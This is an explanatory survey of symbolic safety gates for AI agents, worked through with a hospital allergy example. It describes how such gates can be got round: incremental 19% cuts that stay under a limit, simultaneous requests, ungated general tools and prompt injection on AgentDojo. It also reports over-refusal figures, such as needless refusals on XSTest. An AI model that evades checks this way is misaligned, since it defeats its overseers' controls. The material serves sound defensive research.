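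Even the correct shape only requires that the drug be linked to some group, so the order passes again if the pharmacist links Augmentin to beta-lactamase inhibitors, the group of its other ingredient. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PharmGraph-Auditor, a system that helps pharmacists check prescriptions. It uses a better path, from the drug to its ingredients and from each ingredient to its class. A path can also be too short. If the graph files amoxicillin under aminopenicillins, and aminopenicillins under penicillins, a rule that follows exactly two links from the drug stops at aminopenicillins, one level short. SHACL avoids this by allowing a path to follow the same relation any number of times.

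Requiring more facts also blocks more legitimate orders. A check that requires a drug group could block an order for a bag of saline, which may not have one. If the hospital began stocking a drug yesterday and nobody had entered it in the graph yet, G-SPEC would report it as a hallucination.

In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) studied false alarms of this kind in agents that answer questions by querying knowledge graphs. In one illustration, a check flags a correct query about Dublin's population because the ontology doesn't declare a "population" relation. When applied to real agent answers on UniProt, a protein database, checks based on the experts' own ontology were only slightly more precise than random flags. These agents only read from the graph, so the result may not carry over to drug orders. Still, a hospital would be wise to count the products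 without a group before turning on the new rule.

### Kinds of rule

Vijay and Ethiraj give examples of five kinds of rule. The hospital versions below are invented for comparison.

| Kind of rule | Example from G-SPEC | Hospital version |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The equipment that manages phones' connections may not link directly to the equipment that forwards their data | An order's drug may not belong to a group to which the patient is allergic |
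| Limit on a quantity | A slice, a virtual network reserved for one use, may have at most 100 megabits per second | A daily dose may not exceed the drug's maximum |
| Permitted state | Equipment must be active or on standby | The prescriber's registration must be current |
| Freshness of data | The record of a piece of equipment must be no more than 15 seconds old | The patient's last kidney test must be no more than 48 hours old |
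| Size of change | A plan may not change capacity by more than 20% | A plan may not stop more than two of a patient's medicines |

Of the 88 shapes in the tests, 47 are for structure, 23 for quantities and 18 for states. None are for freshness or size of change, so the tests apparently did not cover those two kinds of rule.

Most of the printed examples have the same gap as the allergy rule. Equipment with no recorded status passes the rule about permitted states, because SHACL tests only the values that are present. Equipment with no timestamp passes the freshness rule for a similar reason. Each of these rules needs a second rule that requires the value to exist.

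The freshness rule makes the agent wait for newer data when a record is too old. It does not help if a cable fails one second after the last update. Vijay and Ethiraj leave such cases to safeguards at lower levels of the network. For allergies, the useful date is when someone last asked the patient about them, which may be long before the last edit to the record.

The rule on size of change is meant to limit the damage from a single bad or malicious plan. The text applies it to the total capacity of all slices, but the printed shape requires each slice's planned capacity to be between 80 and 120. These numbers work as percentages only if the software records capacity as a percentage. The shape would also reject a plan that moved a quarter of one slice's capacity to another, although the total stayed the same. An agent could also cut capacity by 19% in each of five successive plans, passing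 every time, and leave the network with about 35% of its original capacity.

Stopping that requires a rule that takes earlier actions into account. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes one way to write such rules without a knowledge graph. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), evaluates each request separately. Dogwood, released in late July 2026, adds conditions on the agent's history, such as a running total or an earlier approval.

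Such rules can still fail when requests arrive together. In AWS's example, an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished. If the rule adds up requested transfers instead, it denies the third.

Simulated copies have the same weakness. Suppose that, at the same moment, two agents each order 3 grams of paracetamol a day for Ana, whose daily limit is 4 grams. Each copy contains only one agent's order, so both orders pass. The gate has to check plans one at a time or include pending orders in every copy.

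AWS has tools that can prove general facts about a set of Cedar policies, but they do not work on Dogwood's conditions about the past.

### One rule for many kinds of thing

A shape that targets a class also covers its subclasses, which is called inheritance. A single G-SPEC shape can apply to every kind of network function, including vendor-specific versions. In the hospital, a shape for orders could cover discharge prescriptions if the graph contains the triple "discharge prescription, subclass of, order". When the hospital introduces another kind of order, staff add one triple and all the existing rules for orders apply to it.

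If they forget the triple, the processor skips the new orders without reporting an error, as it does with any order that nobody has labelled as an order. To be safe, a gate could refuse any action that creates something no shape covers.

Because the graph already lists the types and subtypes of equipment, programmers don't have to maintain a second copy in the program. This benefit is smaller than the one Vijay and Ethiraj estimate. They say conventional scripts would need at least 450 rules for a network of 450 nodes, about five times as many as their 88 shapes. Their estimate assumes a separate rule for every node, but few programmers would write rules that way, since an ordinary program can apply one test to all equipment of a given type.

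### When a rule needs a graph

Many rules can be checked using only the values in the tool call, without any stored facts. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes Cedar rules for an agent that works with medical records. One requires a medication order's intent field to be "order", and another specifies the form of the patient reference. The rules also require the user to confirm that someone has reviewed the patient's allergies, which is apparently checked by looking for words such as "reviewed" or "none" in the user's message. Ana's amoxicillin order would pass if the doctor typed that her allergies had been reviewed.

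Some commercial gates can only run checks of this kind. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, policies in its AgentCore Gateway can use a tool's input values and the caller's identity but cannot refer to entities outside the service. Such a policy could forbid amoxicillin for everyone, but it could not look up Ana's allergies. Adding an "allergies" field to the tool would not fix this if the model filled it in, because the gate would then depend on the model's answer.

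Other rules need stored facts, though not necessarily a graph. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder, "Team Reference Sheet", is restricted to human resources staff and managers. The tool call contains the recipient and the file paths, but nothing that indicates the restriction.

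Wu and Gong's gate, Sentinel, stores the restriction in a graph. Like G-SPEC, it applies the proposed action to a copy of the graph and tests the result, but it can also ask the user to clarify when it lacks the facts to decide. For this case, a table of files with a column for the permitted audience would work just as well.

When an agent reads several documents and then tries to send an email, Sentinel adds a "data flows to" link from each document to the recipient and blocks the email if any of these links breaks a rule. An agent can therefore read a confidential financial report, but it cannot then send an outside partner a summary of everything it has read. These checks depend on a complete graph. When Wu and Gong removed a random 10% of the entities, the average share of violations that Sentinel blocked in their test cases fell from 100% to 87%.

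Most rules in published tests do not need a graph. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* examines the written requirements for three agents and identifies 93 that a symbolic check could enforce. Validating a tool call before it runs is enough for 81% of these requirements for a customer service agent, 65% for a car's voice assistant and 47% for a medical records agent. Some of these checks look up stored facts, such as who owns a ticket, but none of the paper's techniques relies on a knowledge graph. Adding other simple measures, such as fixed confirmation prompts, brings the total to 95%. The medical requirements came from language models, so the percentages might differ for a real hospital's rules.

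A graph is most useful when a rule has to follow a number of links that isn't known in advance. Zhu and colleagues therefore store their drug information in two forms. Ordinary tables hold dose limits, because a table's index can quickly find the rule for, say, patients over 65 with poor kidney function. Allergies, drug interactions and duplicate treatments go in a graph, where following a link takes the same time however large the graph is. Their own analysis shows that tables can follow links too, with an index search for each one, although they call the division a theoretical necessity. The extra searches would hardly matter for the short path from Ana's order to penicillins.

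Vijay and Ethiraj make a similar argument for SHACL. They chose it over Open Policy Agent, a widely used program that tests requests against written rules, on the grounds that Open Policy Agent has no built-in way to follow several links in a graph. But the *Graphs* page of Open Policy Agent's documentation lists one built-in function that finds every node reachable from a starting point and another that returns the paths, though a developer must first turn the data into a list of each node's neighbours. SHACL is more convenient when the data is already in a graph, because a rule can name the relations to follow and apply to subclasses automatically.

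### The cost in time

G-SPEC's check took 142 milliseconds on the 450-node network, while the model took about 2.1 seconds to produce a plan. Vijay and Ethiraj also tested 50 faults on each of several larger synthetic networks. They summarise the timings with the formula 142 × (k/12)^1.2 milliseconds, where k is the number of nodes in the affected part of the graph.

| Nodes in the network | Nodes in the affected part | Measured time | Time from the formula |
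|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 12 | 142 ms | 142 ms |
| 1,000 | 15 | 148 ms | 186 ms |
| 5,000 | 24 | 167 ms | 326 ms |
| 10,000 | 31 | 196 ms | 444 ms |
| 50,000 | 42 | 268 ms | 639 ms |
| 100,000 | 48 | 314 ms | 749 ms |

The largest network has 222 times as many nodes as the smallest, but checking it took only 2.2 times as long because the check covers only the affected part of the network. The formula implies that time grows slightly faster than the size of the affected part, but the measured times grew more slowly. An exponent of about 0.57 would match the first and last rows.

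Vijay and Ethiraj consider the delay acceptable for tasks such as starting new network software, which takes 15 to 45 seconds, but too long for radio controls that must respond within 10 milliseconds. A doctor would hardly notice the delay. But a hospital's graph could be harder to handle than these networks, which had about three links per node. Thousands of patients may be linked to penicillins, and software that copied everything within two links of amoxicillin would copy all those patients. The software should follow allergy links only from the patient named in the order.

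Sentinel's check takes less than a millisecond on a graph of about 100 nodes. It applies only seven rules to the proposed changes instead of examining a whole region of the graph. According to Wu and Gong's analysis, the time depends on the number of changes, not the size of the graph.

Developers could avoid the repeated check for some actions. *SHACL Validation under Graph Updates (Extended Paper)* (Ahmetaj, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for proving in advance that a given sequence of updates will keep every valid graph valid. Cancelling an order, for instance, can never create an allergy conflict, so a gate with a proof of this could skip the allergy rule for cancellations. No such proof exists for ordering amoxicillin, because the order would break the rule for any patient with a penicillin allergy.

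## Turning written policies into rules a machine can check

A gate needs its rules in a formal language, but organisations write their policies in prose. Each new version of a policy has to be translated into rules. The facts of each case also have to be put into the terms the rules use, a step called grounding, every time the gate runs.

Suppose a hospital's policy for its chatbot says "Do not advise patients to take a drug to which they are allergic." A programmer might turn this into a rule that blocks a reply if it recommends a drug from a group the patient is allergic to. A patient then writes that penicillin gave her hives as a child, and the chatbot drafts a reply telling her to finish the capsules left over from her last ear infection. The rule cannot block this reply until the software infers that hives suggest an allergy and that the capsules are probably amoxicillin, a type of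 penicillin.

A knowledge graph can turn part of this work into a lookup, but it does not help with the capsules. If Ana's record contains the triple about her allergy, the software can look it up instead of interpreting her message, although someone had to interpret her history when they entered the triple.

Language models can do both translations, and five recent systems use these models in different ways. None of the five stores facts about named things in a knowledge graph, so their results are evidence about written rules in general.

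### Rules that cannot work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often a language model makes mistakes when it writes the rules. NOMOS turns a written policy into a gate for tool calls in four steps:

1. Software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, proposes rules that block certain tools under a certain condition. It has to choose the condition from a list that people prepared. It goes through the policy five times.
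3. Fixed checks repair or reject rules that could not work with the available tools, and the software keeps the rules that a majority of the five attempts produced.
4. The software saves these rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

The rules are strict, and the gate uses no model at runtime. A separate short program tests each condition on the list against the user's own messages and the results of earlier tool calls. The programs ignore the agent's claims, so the gate is unaffected if a malicious document leads the agent to conclude that the user has approved a transfer.

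Yu and colleagues applied this to two policies from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The model proposed 79 rules for an airline and 53 for a retailer, counting repeats. The checks found structural defects in 29 of the airline rules (36.7%) and 7 of the retail rules (13.2%). For example, the retailer's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two used for authentication, until the customer was authenticated. After the repairs and the vote, the gate had 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

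The researchers generated a new set of candidates with all the checks switched off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never work. With the checks on, every rule could work. A larger commercial model also made such mistakes, though less often. Six of its 91 airline candidates depended on a value that the tool does not accept, and one of its finished rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

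These error rates don't count rules that run but have the wrong meaning. For example, a telecoms policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbids payment requests when a bill is overdue, which is the only time agents should send them. The rule passed every fixed check, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

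A replay catches only gross errors of this kind, because the software flags a rule only when it would refuse at least 90% of the calls to a tool. For example, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. The compiled rule blocks the upgrades too, and the replay did not flag it. The handwritten rules used for comparison contain the same mistake.

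A model can also leave rules out. NOMOS produced candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. When the agent had no gate, the hand-written rules would have refused 234 of its airline calls and 190 of its retail calls. The compiled rules would have refused 97.4% of those airline calls and 80.5% of those retail calls. Yu and colleagues cite a similar pattern in AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. For agents that control robots, the rules a language model wrote had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so omissions were far more common than false alarms.

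### What the compiled rules achieved

Yu and colleagues scored NOMOS with the hand-written rules, because a gate will always look good when judged by the rules it enforces. They measured the share of data-changing calls that broke a rule, not the share of runs with a violation. The gate cut this share from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The starting figures fall to 36.8% and 13.6% if one reads the policy as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several changes announced together.

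Part of the airline result comes from the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the gate and 353 without it. It still completed slightly more tasks with the gate (47.6% versus 39.2%), because a forbidden change usually makes an airline task fail. That difference could be chance, but the agent was significantly more likely with the gate to succeed at the same task two, three or four times in a row. The success rate on retail tasks hardly changed.

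The gate also did well on AgentDojo, which tests whether text hidden in emails, files or web pages can hijack an agent. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one page of policy for each of its four settings.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
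| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, files and calendar) | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The collapse in the chat setting comes from a rule that the agent may write only to people, channels and addresses the user has named. Office workers often ask an assistant to act on something it has to look up, such as an article a colleague posted, and the gate cannot distinguish these requests from attacks.

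Fixed programs make grounding errors too. The program that tests whether a user has asked for a change looks for certain verbs. "Add" was not among them, so the gate blocked the agent from adding an event to a calendar. In another run, the gate blocked the agent from deleting file 11, as the user had asked it to do. The agent then deleted file 1, and the gate allowed it because the number 1 appeared in a numbered list in the request.

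### When the facts are uncertain

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a chatbot's answers using facts that each have a probability, whereas NOMOS treats every fact as true or false. For each condition in the policy, such as "the response refuses", a language model reads the request and the draft answer, and the software records the probability the model gives to "True" as opposed to "False" as its next word. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with uncertain facts, then calculates how likely the draft is to break each rule.

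For Ana, a model might give 0.9 to "the patient is allergic to penicillins" and 0.7 to "the reply recommends a penicillin". The rule fires if both are true. If the two facts are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, the probability that the rule fires is

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

The hospital has to choose a threshold score above which it blocks a reply. Suppose the chatbot drafts 400 replies, 100 at each of the scores 0.10, 0.40, 0.63 and 0.90. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 63 of the 100 replies scored 0.63 break the rule.

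| Threshold | Harmful replies let through | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 47 |
| 0.7 | 113 | 10 |

The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If p is the probability that a reply is harmful, H is the harm from passing a harmful reply and R is the harm from blocking a harmless one, then the expected harm is pH from passing the reply and (1 − p)R from blocking it. Blocking is better when p is greater than R/(R + H). A hospital that considers a missed allergy nine times as bad as a needless refusal should therefore block any reply with a probability of harm above 0.1.

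The two facts may not be independent. Doctors avoid giving penicillins to patients with a known allergy, so if Ana is allergic, her leftover capsules are less likely to be amoxicillin. The true probability would then be below 0.63, but no lower than 0.6, because 0.9 and 0.7 add up to 1.6 and the facts must overlap by at least the excess over 1. If the facts tended to occur together, the probability could be as high as 0.7. The error can be much larger when a rule has more conditions. Three facts at 0.75 each give 0.42 under independence, but 0.75 if they always occur together, so assuming independence may keep a detailed rule from ever reaching the threshold.

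Correlation could matter in one of the real cases that Chatterji and colleagues describe, in which a chatbot refuses to tell a user how to blow up a balloon. The model assigns a probability of 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". From these, ProbLog calculates a 0.539 probability of a needless refusal, just above the threshold of 0.5, so the system instructs the chatbot to answer. Without the assumption of independence, the probability could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.62.

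Another case failed because of grounding. A user asked how to get someone else's official record, and the model gave only 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the response gives harmful instructions". No correlation could lift the combined probability above 0.060, so the draft passed. ProbLog had done its part correctly. (Chatterji and colleagues add that the answer, which sent the user to the relevant government office, was arguably safe.)

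They tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which only sound dangerous. People wrote the policy and its rules with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them by hand. The rules themselves are strict and only the facts are uncertain. Phi-3, a small and now old model, wrote all the answers, and a different model scored them. Converted from percentages to numbers of prompts, the results were:

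| Method | Harmful answers to the 200 unsafe prompts | Needless refusals of the 250 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 44 | 5 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0 | 83 |
| Phi-3 also judges its answers against the policy | 12 | 13 |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 |

Compared with the plain judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and caused 23 more needless refusals. This may be a good trade on XSTest, where nearly half the prompts are unsafe. Most chatbots get a much smaller share of unsafe prompts, so the needless refusals would matter more. The comparison also uses a single threshold, and a plain judge told to be more cautious might have reached a similar balance without any formal logic.

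Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated. A hospital would have to compare the scores with a sample of cases labelled by people before it could use the formula for the best threshold.

### Rules with weights

A strict rule applies in full even if it is slightly wrong. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025), which detects unsafe prompts and answers, instead gives each rule a weight, so a conclusion that breaks a rule becomes less likely but is still possible. Existing classifiers, trained to recognise harmful text, estimate the probability of each category of harm and of "unsafe" overall. People write the rules that connect the categories, such as "self-harm implies unsafe" and "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm".

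R²-Guard considers every possible combination of true and false, known as a world. The score of a world μ for a text x is

F(μ | x) = ∏ᵢ P(μᵢ | x) × exp(Σⱼ wⱼ · [μ satisfies rule j])

The first part multiplies the classifiers' probabilities for the values in that world. In the second part, wⱼ is the weight of rule j, and the bracket is 1 if the world satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. The probability that the text is unsafe is the total score of the worlds in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total score of all worlds.

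Suppose the classifiers give 0.45 to self-harm and 0.48 to unsafe, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 2. Satisfying the rule multiplies a world's score by e², or about 7.39.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of probabilities | Satisfies the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.216 | Yes | 1.60 |
| Yes | No | 0.234 | No | 0.23 |
| No | Yes | 0.264 | Yes | 1.95 |
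| No | No | 0.286 | Yes | 2.11 |

The unsafe worlds add up to 3.55 out of 5.89, so the probability rises from 0.48 to 0.60. In Kang and Li's own example, with more categories and rules, it rises from 0.48 to 0.63. The number of worlds doubles with every added category, so they also offer a faster version that groups related categories and processes one group at a time.

Kang and Li once call the network of categories and implications a knowledge graph. It is a graph in the mathematical sense, but it holds no facts about particular people or things. The people who write the rules are responsible for getting them right. The weights come from training, either on labelled examples or on made-up scores that are consistent with the rules.

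In the preprint of the same paper, Kang and Li (2024) compared R²-Guard with eight other detectors on six sets of prompts. They measured how well each detector separates unsafe from safe prompts at all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. R²-Guard averaged 0.869, while LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier from Meta, scored 0.772. The most useful comparison is with an ensemble that used the same classifiers and took the highest category score, because the main difference between the two is R²-Guard's logic. The ensemble averaged 0.816, so the logic appears to have added about 0.05 in this test.

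R²-Guard's lead over the ensemble was larger on prompts disguised to get past detectors, but this result is harder to interpret. On average across eight types of attack, R²-Guard detected 86.0% of the prompts and the ensemble detected 66.5%. All of these prompts were unsafe, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A rule of the form "this category implies unsafe" with a positive weight always raises the unsafe score of harmless text as well as harmful text, and the test did not measure how many harmless prompts would also have gone over the threshold.

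*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extends weighted rules to web agents and has a language model write the rules. GPT-4o reads policy documents, such as the handbook of the software company GitLab, and extracts each policy with its definitions, scope and source. It then writes rules in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until". Further rounds make vague rules more concrete and merge duplicates. Review by human experts is optional. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how vague the rules were, but this does not show whether the rules match the policy.

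They call the result a "logical knowledge graph". It contains conditions, rules and weights, grouped by the action they govern, and no store of facts. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for it and uses models and other tools to decide whether each condition is true. It then compares the probability of the world in which the agent acts with the probability of the world in which it does not:

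allow the action if P(act) − P(do not act) ≥ ε

For example, a rule with a weight of 2 might forbid an agent to delete data without the user's authorisation. If there is no authorisation, only the world without the deletion satisfies the rule, so that world has a probability of 0.88 and the world with the deletion has 0.12, a difference of −0.76. With authorisation, both worlds satisfy the rule and the difference is 0. A value of ε slightly below 0 separates the two cases. But if training had given the rule a weight of 0.1, the difference without authorisation would be only −0.05, and a more tolerant ε would allow the deletion even though the system had detected the violation. Chen and colleagues accept this because some extracted rules may be wrong, and strictly enforcing all of them would block too many legitimate actions.

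Their test set has 3,110 records of agents working on six kinds of website, and half of the records are safe. All the methods below received the same policies, and the figures are averages over two types of attack.

| Method | Accuracy | Safe records flagged | Broken rules identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o checks each rule separately | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% |
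| GuardAgent, which writes checking code for each request | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% |

Checking each rule separately comes closest to replacing the logic with a plain model judgement. This method flags a record as soon as GPT-4o labels one rule as broken, so false alarms accumulate as rules are added. ShieldAgent avoided most of these false alarms, but it also had two specially trained models, moderation tools and a memory of earlier checks, so the nine-point difference in accuracy cannot be attributed to the logic alone.

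The test also favours a system built on written rules. Chen and colleagues made the unsafe records by attacking an agent until it broke one of the policies they had extracted, so the policies cover every harm in the test. ShieldAgent also scored highest on three existing benchmarks, though according to an appendix, the figures for one of them, AgentHarm, "have been slightly perturbed" by 0.1. When ShieldAgent supervised an agent on GitLab tasks, compliance among completed tasks rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half of them still broke a policy.

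### Policies as programs

Some policies are awkward to write as logical rules. A customer-service policy might require the agent to hand the conversation over to a person once a customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. Ordinary code can easily count the complaints, but someone has to recognise when two differently worded complaints are about the same problem.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a policy into a Python program that sends narrow questions to a small language model, extracts simple facts with fixed code and combines the answers. The program is strict and uses no graph. Claude Opus 4.8 writes it, starting with a version that asks a single question containing the whole policy. In each round, Claude runs the program on labelled examples, traces wrong verdicts to a badly worded question or a mistake in the code, and revises the program. Other copies of the model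 generate cases where the program and the policy are likely to disagree. A "teacher" model labels each case from the policy alone, and the case joins the examples only if this label matches the intended one. After at most eight rounds, SCOPE keeps the program that did best on the original, human-labelled examples.

The invented cases improve the translation. Without them, accuracy fell by four to six points on three of the four test tasks and did not change on the fourth. But nobody compares the finished program with the policy line by line, and if the teacher misreads a clause, the program will probably contain the same mistake.

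With GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model they tried, answering the questions, Mazza and Levi report these accuracies:

| Task | Whole policy in one prompt | AFlow, which searches for a workflow of model calls | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing another model's reviews of fitness messages | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Deciding when to hand a customer to a person | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Checking an agent's research plan | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
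| Identifying which items on a screen a user means | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The last task has little to do with safety, but it tests the same skill of applying written instructions to a case.

A better model reduces the benefit. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning and the whole policy in one prompt scored 0.94, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.82, higher than SCOPE with the small model on every task. When SCOPE used the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash on the fitness task, the search ended with a single, better-worded question and no logic, and accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.93. The programs still cost less to run and give more consistent answers. Over five runs of the last task, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of the cases, while two cheaper models running the SCOPE program did so on 5–7%.

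### What counts as symbolic

Hong and colleagues (2026), who also ran experiments with symbolic rules, say that a guardrail gives no guarantee if a language model writes or applies its rules. By this standard, none of the five systems gives a guarantee, because each uses a language model for at least one of the two translations.

| System | Rules written by | Facts of each case decided by | Type of rule | Translation of the policy checked by |
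|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²-Guard | People | Trained classifiers | Weighted | The people who write the rules |
| ShieldAgent | GPT-4o | Models and other tools | Weighted | GPT-4o, and people if they choose |
| PL-Guard | People with GPT-5.5 | A language model | Strict, with uncertain facts | People |
| SCOPE | Claude Opus 4.8 | A small language model and fixed code | Strict | A teacher model and labelled examples |
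| NOMOS | Gemma 4, from a list of conditions written by people | Fixed code | Strict | Fixed checks, a vote and a replay |

The objection is weaker when a model writes rules than when it applies them. Once a rule exists, it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. People can read it, test it, correct it and then leave it unchanged, and an auditor can later see which rule was in force. Yu and colleagues take this view, and treat rules from a model as untrusted until they pass the fixed checks.

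The strength of this reply depends on the check. The fixed checks in NOMOS establish that each rule can work, but not that it matches the policy's meaning. They also examine rules one at a time, so two rules can pass and still block each other's tools. Human review doesn't fully solve the problem either, as the basic economy rule shows. SCOPE's check is weaker in principle because it relies on a model's reading of the policy. Mazza and Levi accept that this approach gives up formal guarantees in order to handle policies that no formal solver could. Still, all of these mistakes are in a file where someone can find them and fix them permanently.

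A model that applies rules can make a new mistake in every case, and nobody can review those mistakes in advance. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, check their scoring, giving it the relevant clauses and the conversation up to each call. It got facts in the record wrong for at least 30 of 159 calls, or 19%. In four of these, it judged that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline for cancellation. The sample contained more violations than normal traffic would, so 19% is not a general error rate. Another 43 disagreements with their scoring were about how to read the policy, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes.

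Such errors do not always lower a model's overall performance. Yu and colleagues also tried replacing their gate with a language model that read the conversation before each data-changing call. The agent completed 47.2% of airline tasks with this model and 47.6% with the gate. Using the model added 347 calls over 250 conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer on average. When a smaller model did the checking, the agent succeeded five times in a row on 16% of tasks, compared with 32% with the gate. This comparison measured completed tasks, so it does not show which method let more violations through.

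Keeping models out of the second translation limits which policies a system can enforce. Fixed code can look up the date of a booking, but it cannot tell whether the person asking about explosives is a novelist. Even in the airline's policy, Yu and colleagues could not use a program to check the clause that requires the agent to list the details of a change before asking for approval. A hospital could therefore accept the strict standard for drug orders, which have separate fields for the drug and the patient, but might still need a language model to check what its chatbot tells Ana about her leftover capsules.

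Auditors also need access to fixed code before they can check it. Yu and colleagues publish every rule that NOMOS enforced, but the programs that test the rules' conditions are proprietary. An auditor can read that a change requires the user's confirmation, but cannot see how the software decides whether the user has confirmed it.

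## What a check can guarantee, and on what assumptions

If a gate uses only fixed code and rules that people can inspect, its developers can argue that certain actions will never run. The argument has five premises:

1. Every action passes through the gate.
2. The graph matches the world in every fact that the rules use.
3. The rules cover the harm in question.
4. The software grounds each case correctly, so the terms in the rules refer to the right people and things.
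5. The checker is sound, meaning that it rejects every action that breaks a rule.

If all five premises hold, the gate is certain to reject an order of amoxicillin for Ana and every other harmful action the rules cover. The logic is hard to dispute, so the value of the guarantee depends on how often the premises are true.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a simpler version. In their model, a program's actions come from a fixed list, some of which are marked as harmful. If a monitor can observe every action and stops the program just before any marked one, it prevents all marked actions and never interferes with a program that avoids them. The proof needs no graph because each action is harmful or harmless in itself. But amoxicillin is dangerous for Ana and useful for the next patient, so a hospital's gate also depends on facts about patients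 and on identifying the right patient.

### Ways around the gate

Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for a design in which every action passes through the check. This property is easy to lose. MedAgentBench, a set of test tasks for agents that work with medical records, gives the agent general tools that can send any read or write request to the records system. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* replaces these with eight specific tools and adds checks to them. If a hospital added the checked tools but forgot to remove the general ones, an agent could resend a refused order through the general ones.

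An assistant can also cause harm without calling a tool. If it tells a nurse that Ana can have amoxicillin from the ward's cupboard, there is no order for the gate to check.

### Stale, missing and wrong facts

Vijay and Ethiraj list an accurate graph among the assumptions behind G-SPEC, their system for repairing mobile networks. They give the example of a link that fails 30 seconds before the graph records the failure. In that time, the gate could approve a plan that uses the failed link.

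Vijay and Ethiraj's freshness rule, which rejects records more than 15 seconds old, catches this only if the timestamp records when the equipment was observed. If it records when the graph was last changed, a reading that took 30 seconds to arrive looks new. They accept that the guarantee is limited by how quickly the graph is updated, and they call the gap between an event and its appearance in the graph the "blind interval". They suggest that a later version could query the equipment directly before approving a plan. This would shorten the interval but not remove it, because a link can fail just after it responds.

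Facts in other graphs go out of date at very different speeds. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) built a graph from the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. Later revisions replaced 68.2% of its 11,157 links, and the median lifetime was 99 days. Some of this turnover probably reflects editing rather than changes in the facts, since the graph included material from opening sentences and section summaries. Still, a single age limit for a whole graph makes little sense. A limit short enough for kidney test results would also reject the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin, which has not changed in decades.

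Graphs that people maintain can also be badly out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) checked questions about obscure facts from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, and found that about 75% of the company headquarters were stale. For example, Wikidata still listed Los Gatos as the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company that moved to San Jose in 2019. The sample came from little-known entries, so the figure does not describe Wikidata as a whole.

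The same audit found facts in the wrong field. For some sculptures, the "creator" field listed the foundry that cast the bronze. An ontology would not catch this unless it required creators to be people, and that rule would wrongly exclude works made by a studio.

A knowledge graph can also be wrong about a number that everyone trusted. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) describes a factory robot that looks up the maximum torque for tightening a screw in a knowledge graph. In the worked example, the limit is 0.60 newton-metres until several screws go in crooked, and the system then lowers it to 0.55 with an expert's approval. Before the change, a plan to tighten a screw to 0.58 would have passed every check. The paper states that its plans are checkable only "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions".

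Building a graph with a language model adds another source of error. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting a medical graph from research papers on diabetes. One used a general language model with 32 billion weights, and the other used GraphMERT, a specialised model with 80 million. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) built its graph without source documents, by prompting GPT-4.1 to write down the knowledge stored in its weights.

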